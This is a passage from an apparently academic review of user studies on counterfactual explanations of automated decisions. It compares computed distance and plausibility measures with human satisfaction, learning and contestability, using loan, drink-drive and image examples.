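A weighted sum does not capture this pattern because it penalises every extra unit of distance equally. A model that limits which changes are acceptable fits the result better. In Choudhury and colleagues' model, for example, distance matters only among the options a person would consider.

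The finding about reasonableness is less damaging to the measures than it seems. The lender's hidden rule was to reject any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, but Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the suggestions. None of the changes shown would have led to approval by itself, so a participant who doubted that two more hours of telework would secure a loan was right.

The study therefore gives better evidence about what people would do than about how they judge true explanations, though participants only said what they would do for an imaginary loan.

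### Computed and perceived plausibility

Participants in these studies judged computer-generated counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) instead asked people to make their own. The images were handwritten digits and simple drawings that a neural network had misclassified. Participants could draw or erase parts of an image to help the network label it correctly.

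In the main experiment, 42 computer science students edited 50 digits. Half were told only to make changes, and the others to make the smallest changes needed. Five more people edited 30 drawings in a pilot. The researchers compared the edits with those of four algorithms: Wachter's method, CEM, CFProto and Revise, which uses a generative model to keep its images realistic.

On the digits, people made larger changes than Wachter's method, CEM and CFProto did. People told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than other people, but their edits were still larger than those of most of the algorithms. When the network mistook a drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found an answer changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

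People's versions were also more typical of the correct class. When the researchers repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and averaged its predictions, the mean score for people's digits was 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' digits. For the drawings, the mean score was 0.71 for people's versions and 0.16 to 0.34 for the algorithms'.

But the task encouraged large edits. Participants wanted to help a program and apparently got no signal when they had changed enough, so a clear correction was the safe choice. They also drew with a pen, which can't make faint changes to scattered pixels. And people might not choose the same explanation from a list that they would make themselves.

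Delaney and colleagues compared each algorithm's image with the average of all the participants' versions. Averaging hides any differences between participants, but it can't explain why people's changes were larger, because the average image is never further from the original than the individual versions are on average.

The study also shows how much computed plausibility depends on the formula. Revise's digits were the most realistic by the local outlier factor, scoring 0.32, compared with 0.08 for CFProto's and 0.06 for people's. But Revise scored lowest in the test that switched off parts of the network.

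In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on images and found that plausibility measures still often disagreed. On handwritten digits, CFProto scored best on IM1 but worst on IM2 and Moran's index. IM1 compares how well two autoencoders rebuild an image, one trained on the new class and one on the old. IM2 compares the new-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes, and Moran's index measures how similar neighbouring pixels are. For CFProto, either IM1 or both of the other measures must therefore differ from what people see as realistic.

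People may not notice computed plausibility. According to Delaney and colleagues, an experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found no evidence that participants could distinguish counterfactuals chosen with a check for realism from those chosen without one.

### Qualities that go with satisfaction

Human ratings of specific qualities predict satisfaction much better than the computed measures do. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 scenarios, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6. They based the scenarios on the output of real algorithms but altered some to include good and bad examples of each quality. After excluding ten careless respondents, they had eight ratings of every scenario from each of 196 people.

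*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* uses these data to predict overall satisfaction from the other seven ratings. In a linear regression, the two best predictors were feasibility and trust that the changes will work. One extra point for either was associated with 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness, the next-best predictor. For scenarios outside the training data, $R^2$ was 0.72.

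*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* also reports that, even without feasibility and trust, the other five qualities explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. People were most satisfied with explanations they found neither too simple nor too complex. An algorithm that always minimises the number of changes could therefore produce explanations that people find too simple.

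The 0.72 isn't directly comparable with the poor predictions from computed measures, because the same person gave all eight ratings in one sitting. Someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it highly on everything. The five ratings in the study by Liedeker and colleagues were so closely correlated that four of them would probably have predicted the fifth well too.

The scenarios also varied far more in quality. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2, partly because some suggestions involved changing age or gender. An actionability filter would have removed those suggestions, and feasibility may matter less among the candidates that remain.

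The ratings differed somewhat by background. The researchers grouped participants with similar rating patterns, and the groups differed in experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) and medicine (p = 0.016), but not significantly in age or education. However, some of the groups consisted of people who gave generally high or low ratings, and people who differ in this way can still agree on which explanation is best.

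### Language models as raters

If satisfaction depends on qualities that only people can judge, a lender would need human raters for every new explanation. Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They averaged the ratings of each scenario, sorted the averages into low, medium and high, and asked the models to predict the category, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

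Without any training on the ratings, GPT-4 was right 58% of the time on six test scenarios, and Llama 3 70B was right 59% of the time. Llama's accuracy rose to 81% after the researchers trained it on the other 24 scenarios. The headline figure of 85% comes from a different split of the data, in which the model had already seen other ratings of the same scenarios. Those ratings would have helped it considerably, since people tend to agree in how they rate a scenario.

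On the new scenarios, the trained model predicted satisfaction with 88% accuracy but did worse on feasibility (67%) and trust (50%), the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction. Each figure comes from only six ratings, with results averaged over four runs. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the much more capable ones released since would probably do better.

Domnich and colleagues also trained separate versions of Llama 3 70B on the ratings of four people with different rating patterns.

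| Participant | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 87% |
| B | 58% | 66% |
| C | 69% | 90% |
| D | 69% | 90% |

These results suggest that some people's ratings are predictable and others' are less so. But the test used the easier split, in which the model already had each person's ratings of other qualities of the same scenarios. The model also needed about 190 ratings from each person, far more than a lender could ask of an applicant.

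The test also doesn't show that the personal versions learned anything specific to each person, because the researchers didn't report how well a model trained on everyone's average ratings would have predicted these four people's ratings. If it had done just as well, there would be no reason to train a separate model for each person.

### Are the measures badly computed, or just not personal?

Defenders of the measures can reply that people do care about distance and realism, but that the usual formulas compute them badly. The image studies support this: drawing rotor blades on a helicopter is one simple change to a person but a large one in pixels. People may well prefer small changes, as long as the distance reflects what they see. Plausibility formulas also give conflicting results, so at least some of them measure poorly what people find realistic.

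*Follow the Herd* (2026) proposes a better way to compute cost, based on records of how people's circumstances really change. The more often people in a given situation make a change, the less it costs:

$$\text{cost}(x'\mid x)\propto-\log p(x'\mid x)$$

Suppose one in five people in an applicant's situation later gets an $8,000 raise and one in fifty changes occupation. Under this formula, the new occupation is 2.4 times as large a change as the raise. The plain distance made it ten times as large because any change of category counts as 1.

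Still, a change can be rare because few people want it rather than because it is hard. The formula also rates each change as equally hard for everyone with the same recorded situation, so it can't distinguish the salaried applicant from the van buyer if their records match.

A second reply is that the measures would work if they were fitted to each person. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues that fixed costs limit the usefulness of recourse. In its example, a system keeps suggesting more education to someone who finds this too slow or expensive. The system could instead learn from the person's response and adjust the costs.

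The best evidence for this reply is that personal feature costs predicted 80% of choices in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. Tominaga and colleagues also found significant differences between individuals, though these may partly reflect how generously each person rates on a seven-point scale.

However, a lack of personal feature weights can't easily explain the weak results of Liedeker and colleagues. If everyone judged explanations by distance, using their own feature weights, the average judgement would equal the distance calculated with the average weights. A single well-chosen set of weights could then predict the average ratings. The failure to predict those averages therefore points to poor formulas, missing qualities or too little data.

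Both replies face the problem that the measures leave out some qualities people value. Personal costs are meant to capture something close to feasibility, but none of the standard measures captures whether a person would believe that a change will work. Some of the easiest suggestions in the car loan study were also the least convincing. Even if a lender knew exactly how easy it would be for an applicant to telework two more hours a day, the applicant would still have good reason to doubt that doing so would get them a loan.

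## Whether the explanation people prefer is the one that helps them

A refused applicant may want to understand the model, get a loan next time, or contest the refusal. Even for one person and one decision, these aims can call for different counterfactuals. Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 4 for every $1,000 borrowed, and subtracts 30 if the applicant was born abroad. The applicant on a fixed salary was born abroad and is 24 points short of approval. Any one of these changes would be enough:

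| Change | Points gained | Plain distance | What the applicant could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 more income | 24 | 0.10 | Learning how much income the model requires |
| $6,000 smaller loan | 24 | 0.20 | Getting a loan |
| Born in the country | 30 | 1.00 | Contesting the refusal |

A lender that chooses explanations by plain distance would show the raise, and one that asks applicants how hard each change would be for them would show the smaller loan. Neither would show the country of birth, which an actionability filter would remove anyway. Yet this applicant might need all three. They could take the smaller loan now because they need the money, and still complain that the model penalises people born abroad. To understand the model, they would need at least the raise and the smaller loan, which together show that borrowing $1,000 less has the same effect as earning about $1,333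 more.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the lender wants to help. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, and the lender may prefer that nobody finds it.

Most of the preferences measured so far concern recourse or general satisfaction. For example, Choudhury and colleagues asked people which change they would be more willing to act on. People could prefer one explanation but learn more from another. Several experiments have measured learning directly.

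### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had people play a game in which they looked after a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants to feed the pack, which grew or shrank depending on the diet. The players didn't know the rule, which was that plant 2 made the pack grow only in combination with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5.

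After every second round, players saw which diets would have worked better than the ones they had chosen. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, which changed their own diet as little as possible. The other group saw plausible counterfactuals, which had to be real cases from the model's training data and so usually differed more from the player's diet. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach people more, because they give a truer picture of the data.

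The closest group did better instead, with significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. Of 100 participants, 74 passed the checks for careless play, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Each round multiplies the previous pack, however, so a small early advantage grows, and the final gap may exaggerate how much more the closest group had learned.

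The closest group was no better at identifying which plants mattered. Its members classified an average of 2.9 of the five plants correctly as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 3.2 in the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The two groups didn't differ significantly, but only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing. Players could choose a better diet by copying the suggestions without working out the rule, so pack size probably measures how useful the counterfactuals were as advice at least as much as it measures understanding of the model.

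The two groups of players rated their feedback about equally, even though their results differed. On a five-point scale, the closest group rated its helpfulness at 3.70 and the plausible group at 3.64. The groups also gave similar answers about whether they could use the feedback and whether it would help others. A developer who relied on such a survey would have had no reason to choose one kind over the other. But each player saw only one kind, so the study can't show which kind players would have preferred if they had seen both, or whether they could have told the two apart.

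Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes are easier to take in and feel more plausible because they resemble what really happened. They also point out that realism can't help much in an alien world, where newcomers have no idea what is normal. Loan applicants know something about incomes and jobs, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. In 40 training cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the app's decision. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another also saw a cause ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged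 40 new cases without help.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures cover both phases. The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but only by about two correct answers in 40. It was not significantly more accurate than the group that saw causes, although it was much more satisfied and trusting. Relative to how much participants varied, the gap in satisfaction between these two groups was about three times the gap in accuracy. A developer relying on the ratings would therefore have overestimated how much more people learn from counterfactuals than from causes.

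The kind of feature mattered too. Between training and testing, participants got better at judging cases by gender and by whether the drinker had a full stomach, but not by units drunk, body weight or drinking time, which are numerical. Warren and colleagues suspect that features are harder when they have more possible values, since drinking time took 60 values in their cases and gender only two.

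This improvement was about the same whichever explanation people saw, so it doesn't prove that counterfactuals with categories are better explanations. It does suggest that people learn more easily about categories. That is a problem for methods that minimise distance, which tend to rank categories last because the usual formula treats any change of category as very large. The low ranking may do little harm when people want recourse, since advice to change a category such as gender is useless.

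In the 2024 experiment that compared single values with ranges, VanNostrand and colleagues found that the choice of numbers, sentences or graphics changed how fast people answered and how strongly ranges affected their confidence. It did not change their understanding. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of the three explains a decision best. People also wanted a justification for the explanations, which neither single values nor ranges gave them.

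More recent evidence on ranges is mixed. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw either feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals with ranges.

When participants could see the AI's prediction and the explanation, only those shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The estimated benefit of single counterfactuals was three quarters that of ranges and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The types of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior.

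The researchers then took the explanations away and asked participants to guess what the AI would predict for other houses. No group did significantly better than any other. The ranges had helped people use a prediction they were shown, but there was no sign that people had learned how the model works.

People who had seen ranges were nevertheless more willing to let the AI estimate prices for them, as long as they had full information about the house. This was usually sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. Relying on a worse model in the same way would be harmful.

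### UFCE and DiCE in the same game

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the alien game to compare DiCE with UFCE, which searches within limits set by the user. Players had a budget for leaves, had to find a healthy diet on three planets, and earned 5 points for each success. If a diet failed, players in the UFCE and DiCE groups could press a button for a suggestion, while a control group got no help. The analysis includes 70 of the 101 participants, with 24 in the control group, 20 in the UFCE group and 26 in the DiCE group.

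Both methods worked within the ranges that players entered, so the study compares two ways of using those ranges. It can't show how much it helps to ask for ranges at all.

Players given UFCE's suggestions scored significantly higher than those given DiCE's, who scored significantly higher than the control group. Both groups were also better than the control group at identifying the plants that mattered, with no significant difference between them. UFCE therefore helped players solve the task better than DiCE did, but the study found no clear evidence that it helped them understand the task better.

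The survey only partly supports the abstract's other claim, that UFCE led to greater satisfaction and trust. Players with UFCE gave significantly more favorable answers than players with DiCE on four of the 16 questions comparing the methods. They were more likely to say that they had learned from the suggestions, had used them, were confident in them and felt safe relying on them. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than four such differences, but none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for asking 16 questions. Satisfaction with the suggestions did not differ significantly, at 3.8 out of 5 for UFCE and 3.4 for DiCE.

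All three groups trusted the system's predictions about equally, although the control group had done much worse in the game. As in the first alien experiment, people's general opinion of the system didn't reflect how well they had done with it.

### Contesting a decision

Someone who thinks a decision was wrong needs an explanation that helps them challenge it. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. They argue that no procedure can generate a single counterfactual that gives everyone the grounds they need, because decisions go wrong in different ways.

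In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to complain of discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on that counterfactual no matter how far it is from his actual case, since any measure of distance is open to dispute.

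Checking one feature at a time isn't enough either. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With $k$ features that each have two values, there are $2^k-1$ combinations of changes to check, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

A computer can check 1,023 versions of an application very quickly, and the lender would need to report only those that change the decision, though Huang and Grote see this growth as a serious problem. Grounds that depend on a person's own history are harder to find automatically. Huang and Grote describe a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. This prediction is reasonable for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much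 iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only because he knows he has thalassemia and how it affects iron levels.

Sometimes a counterfactual is the wrong thing to give someone. If a bank has recorded a person's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual about those debts could expose the mistake, because the person would see that they already meet the condition. But they would need luck to get that one, so it is simpler to show applicants their records and ask them to check for errors.

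Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves as an alternative to a better selection rule. The salaried applicant could submit the same application with a different country of birth and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, they could try changing something else.

Huang and Grote acknowledge several problems with this:

- Repeated questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, so the lender would have to limit their number, which also lowers the chance of finding an error.
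- People may not know what to ask. A patient with a headache knows their own habits but may not realise which one matters, and a job applicant may not suspect that a personality test counted against them because of a mental illness.
- Applicants who understand the model could manipulate it, and this is easier for people who are already well off.
- Institutions may have to reveal business secrets, or meet higher standards of openness than they do for human decisions.

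Huang and Grote suggest helping people choose their questions by giving them a summary of the features that most affect the model's output, and access to case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. This would add to the cost, and they leave open how much is acceptable. They present the scheme as a practical proposal and have not tested it with real applicants.

People asking these questions can also miss discrimination altogether. A model that isn't given race may use postcodes that closely match it. Changing the applicant's race would then have no effect, and they would have to think of changing the postcode.

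### What selection can hide

Features that matter for contesting a decision seldom matter for recourse. Huang and Grote point out that the characteristics lenders and employers must not use, such as race, gender and age, tend to be hard to change. A rule that favours explanations with easy changes will therefore tend to leave out evidence of discrimination.

The actionability filter is the clearest case. Stępka and colleagues discarded 18 of one person's candidate counterfactuals because they altered race, sex or native country. That was right for someone seeking recourse. But someone checking whether the model discriminated would have started with those 18, even though they don't prove discrimination, since some may have changed other features too.

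Methods that learn how hard each change is for a particular user have the same problem. Nobody can change where they were born, so a system that learns perfectly what is hard for the salaried applicant will never mention birthplace. Offering several explanations doesn't help if all of them leave out what the applicant can't change.

Lenders could also exploit this deliberately. Huang and Grote discuss "explanation hacking", in which a decision maker picks the available counterfactuals that serve its own interests. In the loan example, the lender might prefer to show the counterfactual with the raise, because it would earn more interest on the full loan than on the smaller one, and the applicant would learn nothing about the penalty for being born abroad. This explanation would be true and the closest by plain distance, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the lender had chosen it in good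 faith.

One proposed safeguard is to require the explanation that best shows why the model decided as it did. Huang and Grote think this is too weak, because changing an applicant's race could reverse a refusal even if race wasn't the main reason for it. The lender should therefore not choose the counterfactual when an applicant wants to contest a refusal. The applicant could choose which counterfactual questions to ask, with independent help, and a regulator could require lenders to test the protected features in every refusal and report any that would change the decision.

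### Are people the best judges?

One could object that the applicant has to carry out the advice and so should decide which advice is best. This is largely right for recourse, since only the salaried applicant knows that a raise is impossible, and Tominaga and colleagues found that people distinguish clearly between changes they would and wouldn't make.

Privacy is another reason to let applicants choose for themselves, since they then don't have to disclose an illness or a family problem. A lender that wants to tailor its advice has to find out a lot about the applicant's life, a difficulty that Huang and Grote link to what Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) called the "autonomy paradox".

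People can judge how hard a change would be for them, but not whether it will work. An applicant who likes a suggestion with a single change has no way of knowing that sparse counterfactuals are more likely than realistic ones to fail if the lender replaces its model, as Brughmans and colleagues found. The lender should tell applicants this so they can decide whether a safer change is worth the extra effort.

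The reply is much weaker when the goal is understanding. In the alien game, people's ratings didn't match which counterfactuals led to better play, and in the drink-drive study the difference in ratings was larger than the small difference in accuracy. Someone who has just read an explanation can say whether it was clear, but has to predict new decisions to find out whether they have understood the model. Developers who want to teach people about a model should choose explanations by how well they help people make those predictions, even if people like another kind just as much.

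People who want to contest a decision know their own circumstances well but often misjudge which ones matter legally or affect the model's output. How much they like a counterfactual is irrelevant to whether it helps them contest the decision. In the loan example, the salaried applicant would probably rank being born in the country last of the three changes because it is useless as advice, although it is the only one that could get the refusal overturned.
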